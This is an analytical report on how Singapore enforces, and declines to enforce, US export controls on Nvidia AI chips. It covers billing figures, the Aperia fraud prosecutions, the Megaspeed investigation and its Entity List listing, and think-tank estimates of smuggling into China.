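# Assessments of Singapore's enforcement against AI chip smuggling

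## Singapore's role in the chip trade and the law it enforces

Singapore is one of the world's main trading hubs, and many multinational companies run their Asian sales from there. Since early 2025 US legislators and officials have asked whether it stops advanced AI chips, which the United States restricts, from reaching China. Singapore's government has instead mostly addressed whether anyone there has broken Singapore's own laws.

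AI chips are the processors that developers use to train and run large AI models, and most come from the US company Nvidia. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, began to require a licence to send the most powerful ones to China. Nvidia brought out weaker versions for Chinese buyers, but the US government later restricted several of those too, including the H800 in October 2023. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a licence, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025). US controls still apply after a chip leaves the country, so a trader who re-exports one from a third country can break US law without doing any business in the United States. Officials call it diversion when someone moves a controlled chip to a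 user, use or country that the exporter's declaration or licence did not cover.

Attention turned to Singapore after 20 January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a language model that rivalled American ones and said it had trained the model on H800s. The law firm WilmerHale describes what followed in *The United States and Singapore Signal More Robust Export Control Enforcement*. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party alleged that DeepSeek had obtained restricted Nvidia chips through third parties based in Singapore. US investigators were also examining whether it had, according to The Star's *Three men charged with fraud in Singapore case* (2025). Singapore's trade ministry responded on 1 February by citing Nvidia's statement that it had no reason to believe DeepSeek got any controlled products from Singapore. This is weak evidence because Nvidia sells the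 chips. However, any H800s that DeepSeek bought before October 2023 would have been legal.

### Invoices, deliveries and transit

Part of the suspicion came from Nvidia's accounts, which show very large sales to Singapore. But a sale "to Singapore" can mean several things. A company there may be billed for chips that go straight from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia. It may take delivery of the chips and run them in Singapore. Or it may bring the chips into Singapore and then send them on to another destination, which is called transshipment.

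Nvidia's accounts for fiscal 2025, the year to 26 January 2025, measured invoices. Nvidia reported revenue of $130.5 billion and assigned it to regions by billing location, even where the eventual customer was somewhere else. The regional breakdown in Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region*, a page on a financial data site, puts Singapore at $23.68 billion. That is 18% of the total, ahead of Taiwan and China and behind only the United States. (The figure of 22% that often appears in the press probably comes from a single quarter.)

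On 18 February 2025 Tan See Leng, the Second Minister for Trade and Industry, told Parliament that physical deliveries to Singapore of products sold by Nvidia made up less than 1% of Nvidia's overall revenue. He said these products went mainly to major enterprises and the Singapore government, and that the rest of Nvidia's billing in Singapore involved no physical shipment into the country (*Oral reply to PQs on Singapore's approach to export controls*, 2025). Tan explained that global companies commonly centralise their billing in hubs, according to TrendForce's *Singapore States Less Than 1% of NVIDIA's Revenue Tied to Physical Shipments* (2025).

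The 1% is a share of Nvidia's worldwide revenue, not of its Singapore billing. Tan did not name a period, but if the figure refers to fiscal 2025, 1% is about $1.3 billion. On that basis, at least $22.4 billion of the $23.68 billion billed to Singapore was for goods that went elsewhere, and less than 6% by value arrived in Singapore. The 18% therefore does not measure the volume of chips moving through Singapore's port. The figures don't show where the other $22.4 billion of goods went, because the accounts would list both a legitimate regional sales office and a front company as billing addresses.

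The 1% has a second problem, which matters more for smuggling. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers such as Dell and Super Micro, which it counts as direct customers, and it counts whoever buys the finished server as an indirect customer. Suppose Nvidia sells eight chips to Dell and bills Dell at an American address. Dell builds them into a server and sells it to a trading company in Singapore, which flies it in and then sends it to Malaysia. Nvidia records American revenue. Although the server was physically in Singapore, it would not count towards the 18% or, on the plain meaning of "products sold by Nvidia", towards the 1%.

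Two weeks after Tan's reply, the home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, described a fraud case in which Dell and Super Micro had supplied servers to Singapore-based companies. The servers came into Singapore and then went on to Malaysia. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025) records his assessment that they may have contained Nvidia chips. The law firm Reed Smith gives the reported value of the transactions as about S$500 million, or US$390 million, which is nearly a third of the $1.3 billion ceiling on Nvidia's deliveries. That amount is not negligible, though the comparison is rough because a server's price covers more than its chips and the sales may not fall in the same year.

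The officials who produced the 1% figure may also have checked customs records for other companies' servers, but Tan spoke only of "our checks" and did not describe the method. Even if they checked those records, it is unclear what they counted as a delivery to Singapore. The Ministry of Home Affairs' 2026 statement on the data-centre company Megaspeed, *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd*, described servers that companies had exported through Singapore to Malaysia "without entering the Singapore market". An official could leave such servers out of the count in good faith. The 1% is therefore decent evidence about Nvidia's own sales but weak evidence about servers in transit.

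The meaning of the number has also changed. *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026), a Straits Times report on remarks by Prime Minister Lawrence Wong, gives the 22% alongside a statement that only 1% of the chips are "used" in Singapore. Chips delivered to Singapore are not necessarily used there, since a server can arrive and leave again. Later accounts cannot settle the matter because Nvidia, under *Segment Information* in its filing for fiscal 2026, sorts revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters and no longer includes a line for Singapore.

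### What Customs and the police can act on

Singapore enforces UN Security Council sanctions and aligns its own export control list with the common lists that countries agree on in the multilateral export regimes. It does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, which one country sets alone. Tan gave the US rules on advanced chips as an example.

The main statute is the *Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002* (Singapore Statutes Online). It bars anyone from exporting, transhipping or bringing in transit "strategic goods" without a permit from Singapore Customs. These are military items, or dual-use (civilian and military) items, that the responsible minister has listed by order. A catch-all clause also requires a permit for unlisted goods, but only if the trader knows, has reasonable grounds to suspect or has been told by an officer that they are meant for nuclear, chemical or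 biological weapons or the missiles to deliver them. Training a commercial language model falls far short of that test, and most conventional military uses would not meet it either.

The Act also covers brokering, which means arranging a deal that moves goods from one foreign country to another. This provision would matter for the $22.4 billion of chips that Singapore companies paid for and never handled. But it applies only to listed goods that the minister has specified for this purpose, or to goods for weapons of mass destruction.

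Where the Act applies, Customs has strong powers. Senior officers can demand documents by written notice. Officers can search premises with a magistrate's warrant, or without one if waiting for it would let someone remove the evidence. They can also board ships and vehicles, seize goods and arrest suspects. These powers apply inside free trade zones too. Singapore Customs' *Strategic Goods Control Overview* also describes routine audits of past shipments and physical inspections of suspicious cargo. A first offence carries up to two years in prison, a fine of up to the greater of S$100,000 and three times the value of the goods, or both.

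A 2023 case summarised by Reed Smith shows how this works for a listed item. A Singapore company obtained a sonar system from Norway by naming an Indonesian end user (the person or company that will finally hold and use the goods), when the real one was in Myanmar. Parts of the system were on Singapore's list. The company was fined more than S$1.1 million for exporting strategic goods without permits, and the prosecution did not depend on the lie to Norway.

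Customs has broader but weaker powers over ordinary goods. The *Regulation of Imports and Exports Act 1995*, also on Singapore Statutes Online, covers the registration, regulation and control of imports and exports in general. It matters for chips because of the paperwork involved. Reed Smith notes that since 8 April 2025 traders have had to declare the country of final destination and can no longer simply rely on the consignee's address on the invoice. Later that year, Singapore Customs' *Circular 09/2025* (2025) asked for fuller descriptions of goods so that officers would know more about what passes through. Customs can investigate a false declaration whether or not the goods are on the strategic list.

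The police rely on sections 424A and 424B of the Penal Code, which make it a crime to make a false representation fraudulently or dishonestly, or to withhold information that one has a legal duty to disclose. Section 424B, which covers contracts for goods and services, came into force only on 28 July 2023. Prosecutors need not prove that the lie deceived anyone, as the Ministry of Home Affairs explained in *Commencement of Section 424B of the Penal Code* (2023), though honest business mistakes are not offences. The maximum sentence is 20 years, ten times the maximum for a first offence under the export control statute, which may help explain why the server cases are fraud cases.

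Now take a chip that only the United States controls. A Singapore company buys a server containing it, tells the supplier nothing false, declares the true destination to Customs and ships the server to a buyer whom US law forbids. The company may have committed a serious offence in the United States. In Singapore it has exported an unlisted item with correct papers, and none of the provisions above reaches it. (A particular server might happen to meet a technical specification on Singapore's own list, and then it would need a permit like any other strategic good.)

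Sharing evidence is also harder in such a case. Without consent, Customs may give foreign prosecutors information gathered under the Act only if their case involves strategic goods or something usable for weapons of mass destruction, and disclosure is unlikely to harm Singapore's essential interests. These conditions limit the help that Tan promised US investigators "to the extent our law permits".

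### The defence of the policy, and the objection

Singapore's government puts the first responsibility on companies. In his February reply, Tan said that Singapore had no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral controls, and that the US government expects sellers to check who their buyers are. Singapore expects companies to take foreign rules into account where those rules apply to them, and does not condone deliberately using a Singapore connection to get round them. Tan said the same approach applies to all trading partners. He did not explain why that matters, but the reason is probably that if Singapore enforced US controls, China would soon ask it to enforce Chinese ones.

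He also appealed to self-interest. Singapore's factories mostly make older types of chip, which the US controls barely affect. But its companies and data centres need imported Nvidia hardware, and a reputation for smuggling would put that supply at risk.

Singapore Customs and the trade ministry followed on 4 April 2025 with a *Joint Advisory* (2025) to traders, which repeated the policy and created no new offence. It "encouraged" businesses to screen customers and end users, watch for warning signs such as abnormal shipping routes, and take legal advice. The punishment it threatened was for "fraudulent or dishonest practices".

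The Home Affairs statement of 12 November 2026 opens with nearly the same position in slightly narrower wording. In 2025 the government said it did not condone companies deliberately circumventing foreign controls, and the 2026 statement adds the qualifier "through fraud or dishonest practices". The change may only be a drafter's choice, but it brings what the government condemns closer to what it can prosecute.

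The obvious objection to a policy that targets dishonesty is that a careful smuggler could arrange for no false statement to be made in Singapore, or could keep the goods out of Singapore and use only a company there. Jamus Lim, an opposition member of Parliament, came close to this point in one of the questions Tan was answering. He asked for the foreign policy reasons behind Singapore's stance on re-exports of such chips since 2023, and how the government would repair its credibility with the United States. Tan restated the stance and gave little reason for it beyond equal treatment.

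In a fuller reply in March 2025, Shanmugam said that Singapore can enforce only its domestic laws and has no visibility beyond its borders, so every country along the chain has to do its part. He thought the existing laws were adequate and the real issue was enforcement, but he did not rule out changing the law after more facts emerged.

The point about visibility is strong, because Singapore's police cannot follow a server into Malaysia, whatever Singapore's law covers. The point about domestic law is weaker, because the government decides what that law covers. Under the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, the minister can add any dual-use item to the list by an order in the government gazette, without a new Act of Parliament, and it would be hard to argue that advanced AI chips have no military use. The government therefore has the legal power to list US-controlled chips and has chosen not to,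 for which there are respectable reasons, including neutrality between Washington and Beijing. The duty to declare a final destination has narrowed the gap for goods that physically pass through Singapore, since a smuggler who wants to hide the destination must now make a false written declaration, but it does not address sales that Singapore companies arrange between two other countries.

By late 2026 Singapore's government was offering to help the United States enforce US export rules. The offer came as Washington imposed a licence requirement on advanced chips bound for Singapore and four other countries (CNA, *Singapore assessing impact of new US chip export controls*, 2026). The prime minister said on 24 November that the two governments were trying to "work out a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement" (Wong Pei Ting, *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as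 Megaspeed probe continues*, 2026). One precedent is post-shipment verification, in which officials visit to check that exported goods are at the location, and with the party, named in the declaration. BIS officers made such a visit to Megaspeed in June 2025. These visits suit hardware that stays in Singapore, but to check servers that have gone on to Malaysia, American officials would also need the Malaysian government's cooperation.

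## The server fraud prosecutions and the Megaspeed investigation

Arguments about Singapore's record often focus on two cases. In one, prosecutors have accused a group of companies and their officers of lying to server makers about who would use the servers. The other is the investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that has reportedly bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Both are part of a wider inquiry that the Singapore police and Customs opened in February 2025. By late November 2026, the inquiry had led to charges against five people and six companies, but none against Megaspeed.

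### The server prosecutions

The inquiry opened in February 2025 after an anonymous tip-off that servers possibly containing Nvidia chips were going to Malaysia, and perhaps on from there. Shanmugam said in March 2025 that the tip-off did not come from any foreign government, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). On 27 February 2025, prosecutors charged three men with fraud by false representation. Two of them, Alan Wei Zhaolun and Aaron Woon Guo Jie, were the chief executive and head of sales of the Aperia Group, a local technology business. The third, Li Ming, allegedly controlled the company Luxuriate Your Life. Prosecutors brought the next charge more than a year later, in April 2026, against Aperia's chief financial officer, Jenny Lim.

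*Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026), a Straits Times report, covers new charges from July 2026 that gave a fuller account of the allegations. Prosecutors say that Wei, Woon and Lim conspired to deceive Dell, Super Micro and the Taiwanese company Asus. Between November 2023 and February 2025, they allegedly told these suppliers that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. Li is accused of less: telling Super Micro twice in November 2023 that he was an employee of Luxuriate Your Life and that the company would hold the servers and lease them out.

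In July, prosecutors also charged four companies, Luxuriate Your Life and three in the Aperia Group. They added money laundering charges against the Aperia executives and a fraudulent trading charge against Li. Police seized about S$1 million from bank accounts and obtained an order blocking the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million.

The charges of 13 November 2026 concern the next step in the supply chain. Shi Bingzhe was a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial when the companies allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. Shi faces 41 charges, apparently one per transaction, each with a maximum of ten years in prison. AsiaOne describes the offence in two different ways, but CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) clearly identifies it as consenting to money laundering by the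 two companies. The police allege that Aperia obtained the servers by fraud, which would make them the proceeds of a crime, and that Shi had reasonable grounds to believe this.

That theory lets prosecutors charge later buyers who never told the suppliers anything. But those charges depend on the first fraud, because if a court finds that Aperia did not lie, there are no criminal proceeds to launder.

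The resale may also explain why prosecutors could bring this case. An Aperia company had allegedly promised to be the end user, and then Aperia International sold servers to somebody else. If so, the sale is evidence that the promise was false, and much of the paperwork is probably in Singapore. Prosecutors don't have to prove where the servers ended up, so a conviction would not establish that any chips reached China. The authorities have said that the servers went to Malaysia and most likely contained items under US export controls, but that doesn't establish it either.

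Reed Smith puts the total value of the servers at S$500 million. Spread over 917 servers, that would be about S$545,000 (US$425,000) each, a believable price for a server with eight of Nvidia's best chips. The two numbers are therefore compatible, but they may not describe the same sales, since Aperia could have bought servers that it never sold to Shi's companies. The tally of five individuals and six companies counts those charged. No verdict had been reported when prosecutors charged Shi, more than 20 months after the first charges.

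### What the two governments say about Megaspeed

Megaspeed sells cloud computing and has offices in Johor, Malaysia, across the strait from Singapore. According to Wong Pei Ting, it came under public scrutiny in October 2025, when the New York Times and other outlets reported that US authorities were investigating whether it had helped Chinese customers obtain controlled Nvidia chips. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*, puts its reported purchases in the billions of dollars. Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026) also refers to billion-dollar prepayments linked to rentals of AI computing.

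Large purchases and Chinese customers do not by themselves show smuggling. A Chinese company can use chips in a Malaysian data centre remotely, without the chips ever entering China. It is not publicly established whether Megaspeed breached US rules by providing such access or by shipping servers to China.

Megaspeed says that it conducts lawful business and complies with US export controls, and that its former chief executive, Alice Huang, left in August 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The company has hired outside counsel for an internal investigation and says that no verifiable evidence supports the reports about it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

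Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs published its account of the investigation on 12 November 2026. The US Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department followed with a joint statement, which The Business Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says it began in 2024* (2026) dates to 16 November. The two accounts, with the later US listing, give this sequence:

| Date | Event | Whose account |
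|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The US Commerce Department opens an investigation of Megaspeed after noticing suspicious activity | US |
| February 2025 | Singapore's police and Customs open their own, covering Megaspeed and several other companies | Singapore |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | US |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list | US |
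| 24 June 2025 | BIS officers carry out a check at Megaspeed and interview Huang; Singapore police interview her the same day and impound her passport | Both, though only Singapore gives the exact day and mentions the passport |
| After the check | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation | US |
| 7 July 2025 | Singapore's police and prosecutors ask US authorities to help secure Super Micro's cooperation | Singapore |
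| From September 2025 | The police repeat the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI | Singapore |
| February 2026 | The police find insufficient evidence against Huang over the declarations, give her a stern warning for inaccurate statements to them, and bar her from returning; she leaves on 26 February | Singapore |
| 23 November 2026 | Commerce adds Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List | US |

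The two governments describe the 24 June visit differently. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs calls it a voluntary check by BIS and says Singapore had not known of American interest in Megaspeed or Huang before then. The US agencies call it an "enforcement action" and say their officers acted with Singaporean law enforcement. On Singapore's account, the two governments had by then spent about four months investigating the same company without sharing information, and the Americans had started earlier.

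US authorities suspect Huang of working for Chinese intelligence, an accusation Beijing calls groundless. Singapore's police were investigating possible false declarations about the purchase of servers, and Singapore says it did not investigate her for espionage.

### Competing explanations for the slow result

Singapore's explanation is that the evidence was abroad. According to the ministry, the police wanted to know whether servers that companies under investigation had sent to Malaysia then went elsewhere, contrary to declarations made in Singapore. To prove such a declaration false, the police would have to show where the servers went. In the Aperia case, proving a resale may be enough. This difference makes Singapore's explanation credible but limited.

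The ministry's specific complaint is that Super Micro provided "limited cooperation". Super Micro could show what its customers had told it about end users, but normally not what happened to a server after it reached Malaysia, unless someone later asked for a repair. Malaysian customs records or a visit to the data centres would be more useful for tracing the servers. The ministry says it also sought information from other destination jurisdictions but does not report what they provided. If Malaysia also gave little, the lack of American help cannot be the whole explanation.

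Super Micro rejects the complaint. A spokesperson told Fortune that Megaspeed had never been a customer and that Super Micro was "engaging with all requests from Singapore authorities to date" (Gerut, 2026, *Super Micro, run by Jensen Huang's friend, says Megaspeed was 'never' its customer*). In careful wording, Super Micro says it "fully cooperated" with US and Taiwanese officials, but in Singapore's case says only that it voluntarily provided information and engaged with requests. A company can respond to every request and still provide little information, so both sides may be telling the truth. The denial that Megaspeed was a customer doesn't settle much either, because if other companies bought the servers, Super Micro's books would list those companies as the buyers.

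US officials have neither confirmed nor contradicted Singapore's complaint about them. They wrote in the joint statement that they wanted to correct inaccurate reporting, but they did not mention Singapore's requests. When the Straits Times asked about cooperation, the FBI did not respond and the State Department had nothing to add, Garekar reports. CBS News' *Singapore held Alice Huang's passport for months, but got little help* (2026) supports Singapore's version, but it relies on unnamed sources and is not independent confirmation if those sources are Singaporean officials.

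In its answer to the Straits Times, the Justice Department pointed to its March 2026 announcement of charges against Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, and two others. They allegedly routed about US$2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to China through a Southeast Asian front company. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due to go on trial in March 2027. One co-defendant pleaded guilty in October 2026. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says it was a victim of the scheme.

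If US investigators were already building that case in the second half of 2025, they had a good reason not to share evidence about Super Micro with a foreign police force. This is a guess, but it fits the dates, since Singapore let Huang leave only weeks before the American charges became public.

Other parts of the outcome were Singapore's own choice. The police concluded that Huang had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed. They needed much less help from abroad to establish this, because she had made the statements to their own officers. They still gave her a stern warning, which ends a matter without a prosecution. The ministry justified this by saying that Singapore had dealt with other cases in a similar way, but it gave no examples. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong later said that the authorities had been thorough and had released her because there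 was no basis for further prosecution. His explanation is in tension with the police's finding about her statements.

The decision made it harder for the police to reach Huang, whose passport they had held for eight months. They then barred her from returning to Singapore while their investigation of Megaspeed continued, and none of the six other people under investigation has been there since it began. But the police could hardly keep a foreigner's passport indefinitely without a charge. Once they had given up on the main offence, they had to either prosecute a lesser one or let her go.

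The United States has been no quicker than Singapore to bring charges over Megaspeed, although Commerce opened its investigation first, can demand records from Nvidia, and enforces rules that cover diversion itself and not just lies about it. By 24 November 2026, no US criminal charge against the company had been reported. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reports that Commerce had paused its inquiry to make way for the criminal one. The Department of Justice counts seventeen defendants charged in six other chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. This suggests that the Megaspeed evidence is hard for both countries to get or interpret. It is also possible that there was no crime, which would explain why neither country has brought charges.

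Taiwan is a more demanding comparison for Singapore. In August 2026, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung indicted nine people for document forgery and breach of trust in a case involving 130 Super Micro servers with Nvidia chips. Like Singapore's prosecutors, they focused on dishonest paperwork. But according to Gerut, 74 of the servers reached China and customs intercepted the rest. Singapore has not reported comparable tracing or interceptions in either of its cases.

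### The Entity List addition and the offer to Washington

The Commerce Department filed its rule on Megaspeed on 23 November 2026, as Federal Register document 2026-23999. The rule names seven companies, of which three are in Singapore: Megaspeed International, Swiftdata and Apex Enterprise Solutions. The others are in Malaysia and Thailand. Anyone sending these companies an item subject to US export rules now needs a licence, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial.

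The stated ground for the listing, as Bot Mutiny quotes the rule, is a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. The listing contains no finding that diversion occurred, and it doesn't identify any chips that reached an unauthorised user or the route they took. Telecompaper's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary in chip crackdown* identifies Apex as part of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which says that Apex never diverted controlled chips and that it will pursue all legal avenues.

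BIS and the other agencies on its review committee only had to find a risk to make the listing, and they could act without notice or a hearing. Singapore's prosecutors would have to prove a particular false statement in court. The same evidence could easily justify the listing but fail to support a charge, so the listing does not prove that Singapore's police missed something.

The timing of the listing is also a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier, so the immediate effect on Megaspeed's supply of new Nvidia chips was probably small, although the listing also covers indirect purchases and other US goods. The listing came about two weeks after the company became the subject of a public scandal, and after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and members of Congress had complained about the delay. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their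 Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, had already noted that BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025. According to The Straits Times, Reuters reported that the administration was holding back the listing of more than 100 other companies to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. Diplomacy therefore seems to have influenced the date at least as much as the state of the case against Megaspeed did.

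Lawrence Wong responded in Canberra on 24 November, a few hours after the listing. He said that Singapore did not want companies to use it as a "conduit" for getting around US controls, and that it was working with Washington on information sharing and on the mechanism for the US to do its own enforcement. He called this complex because Singapore does not have full information on where the chips end up. Singapore was also looking into other companies that might be using its position as a trading hub to reroute advanced chips.

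He was milder about American help than his home affairs ministry had been. "We did ask for some information," he said. "Not all of it was forthcoming." He added that the two governments were still trying to identify the end users of Megaspeed's chips and verify the documents behind the transactions. Singapore had by then been investigating for 21 months, and the United States for longer.

The mechanism would fit Singapore's policy of not enforcing other countries' controls, but it would mainly send evidence from Singapore to the United States. Singapore's police have been asking for evidence from the United States, and they would gain only if Washington also agreed to share what it gets from suppliers such as Super Micro.

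## Think tank estimates of chip smuggling and what they say about Singapore

Neither the server prosecutions nor the Megaspeed investigation has publicly established how many chips reached China, if any did, so people gauge the scale from estimates of total smuggling. Later estimates build on one from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

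Two of their four arguments are reasons to expect smuggling. Chinese traders have a long record of getting around US controls, and the incentive is strong because American chips are better. Only two of the 22 notable AI models built entirely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips. Neither argument shows how much smuggling takes place.

The other two do. Journalists at six news outlets had described large deals, such as a broker's $120 million order for 2,400 H100s, then Nvidia's best chips. Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for servers with controlled chips and 75 for individual cards. Sellers who stated their stock had an average of about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. Applying those averages to all 132 listings gives 98,400 chips, which is presumably how they reached an implied stock of around 100,000.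 But only some sellers, all on one site, stated their stock, and several dealers could be advertising the same goods. Grunewald and Fist call the data "patchy and likely unreliable" and treat it mainly as evidence that a market exists.

### How the model reaches 140,000

The estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and records the spread of results. The estimate covers two smuggling routes.

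On the first, shell companies buy fairly small batches from resellers and send them to China. The model multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. The Wall Street Journal had counted about 70 sellers and verified 25, so Grunewald and Fist used a range of 38 to 150. They assumed each seller sold 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year.

In the second route, cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia act as fronts. The model assumes one to ten of them, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99%. Grunewald and Fist gave a 75% chance that smugglers used only the first route on a large scale, a 20% chance that they used both, and about a 5% chance that the whole framework was wrong.

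The estimate depends most on sales per seller, because the assumed number of sellers varies only fourfold while assumed sales vary almost sixtyfold. The middle of each range on a logarithmic scale is about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips a year, which multiply to roughly 118,000, close to the published median. In the researchers' tally of news reports, sales averaged only about 200 chips a year, the bottom of their range. They extended the range upward because reporters had also described single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and a few sellers of that size would raise the average. At 200 chips each, 75 sellers would have sold only 15,000, so the estimated scale of smuggling depends heavily on how typical those large orders were. The cloud route mainly raises the top of the overall estimate, since at its maximum it would add nearly a million chips.

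Grunewald and Fist write in one place that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 chips were smuggled, and in another that this is "more likely than not". The model supports only the weaker wording.

In CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), the same two researchers guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or plausibly the low thousands, would reach China that year. The later estimate of 140,000 is roughly a hundred times higher, partly because smuggling grew. Reporters found deals for tens of chips in 2023 and for hundreds or thousands in 2024. Buyers also had more reason to smuggle after the United States restricted the H800 in October 2023.

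But much of the rise comes from the researchers revising their expectations. In 2023 they forecast a 50% chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024 if there was a concerted effort. Their later median estimate for 2024 is eleven times higher. Very roughly, they had expected a tenfold rise from 2023, and what they learned afterwards added another factor of ten. Part of that second increase may be because smuggling grew faster than they had expected. They did not re-estimate 2023 with the new model. If their figure for that year was too low, which is likely given how little information they had, smuggling grew less than the two papers imply.

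### Newer figures

The Financial Times published a dollar estimate in July 2025, which Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* summarises. The research group Epoch AI made a broader estimate in *Diversion and resale* (2026), using "H100-equivalents", which express chips of different power as a number of H100s. (One of Nvidia's newer B200s counts as about 2.5.) Epoch AI researcher Isabel Juniewicz later compared customs records in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, looking for servers that China recorded as imports but Malaysia did not record as exports. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, counted only shipments it could find in trade data.

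| Source | Period | Figure | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips; median 140,000 | Simulation from seller counts, reported deals and possible cloud fronts |
| Financial Times, via Engadget | Three months from April 2025 | About $1 billion of chips | Sales contracts, company documents and people with direct knowledge |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents; median 660,000 | Blend of two simulations, one of chips leaving legal channels and one of sales in China |
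| Juniewicz | 2024–25 | About $3 billion of servers | Chinese records of $3.8 billion in imports, less Malaysian records of $0.6 billion in exports |
| C4ADS | 2023–25 | 50 shipments worth $13.4 million | Direct count from trade data |

These figures disagree less than they seem to. Epoch AI's 660,000 covers two years and counts newer chips more than once. For 2024 alone it estimates 169,000 chips, close to the CNAS median. The Financial Times figure is at black-market prices and comes to about 24,000 chips by Epoch AI's conversion. Multiplying it by four would give an unreliable yearly total, because it covers the three months after the restriction of the H20, when Chinese buyers had just lost a legal supply. C4ADS's total is tiny because it counted only what the documents named, and it says that its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume. Innocent causes, such as differences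 in how the two countries classify goods, could explain part of the gap in the Malaysian records.

The agreement between Epoch AI and CNAS only partly confirms their estimates, because Epoch AI's simulation of sales inside China reused the CNAS range for the number of sellers in 2024 and most of the range for sales. Epoch AI's other simulation is more independent. It starts from indictments and press investigations, discounts them for false or failed cases, and then scales up for undetected smuggling. Epoch AI assumes that about 25% of smuggling is detected, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%. If the known cases came to 100,000 chips, that range would put the true total between 125,000 and a million.

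### Nvidia's objection and a better one

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spent years insisting there was no evidence of AI chip smuggling, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* By October 2026 the company had softened its position and called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That may be true of the world market, but it overlooks how much smuggling matters to China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provide about 3% of the world's AI computing power but roughly a third of China's.

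A better objection is that the researchers extrapolated their estimates from a few unproven reports, using ranges they chose largely by judgement. Grunewald and Fist concede much of this, writing that they probably understate the difficulty of smuggling because they looked for ways it could succeed, not fail. They say better data is hard to get because US exporters have little legal incentive to find out where their chips end up, and BIS has few staff to look. They offer the estimate as a guide to priorities, not a count of confirmed cases.

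That is a reason not to take the lack of proof as a sign that little smuggling happens, but it doesn't support any particular number. The Super Micro indictment is better evidence of the general scale. According to Epoch AI, US prosecutors allege that $510 million of servers reached China through one scheme in April and May 2025 alone. If a court accepts this, the total for that year can't be in the low thousands, but it would still be unclear whether it was closer to 100,000 or 500,000.

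### Singapore's place in the estimates

Grunewald and Fist say little about Singapore, and some of what they say is weak. Their evidence of smuggling includes the first three server defendants, whom they describe as "suspected of diverting" servers worth $390 million. But the defendants are charged with lying to suppliers, and the charges don't address where the servers ended up.

They also write that Nvidia's "exports to Singapore" made up 18% of its revenue, far more than a region with few AI companies could need, and infer that a reasonable share of the chips was meant for China. But the 18% is the share of revenue invoiced to Singapore, not the share from chips delivered there. This mistake doesn't affect the estimate of 140,000, because the model behind it doesn't use Nvidia's revenue.

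For the model, Grunewald and Fist looked for cloud companies that could serve as fronts in Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam. They did not include Malaysia in that search, although their main example of a shell company is set there. The Information reported that a Malaysian broker helped a Chinese buyer set up a local company with its own website, and rented data-centre space to house the chips in case Nvidia came to inspect. The chips left for China some weeks later. Someone can register such a company online within days for a few thousand dollars, while exposing it can take investigators years. This is as true in Singapore as in Malaysia, but it is not a finding about Singapore's police.

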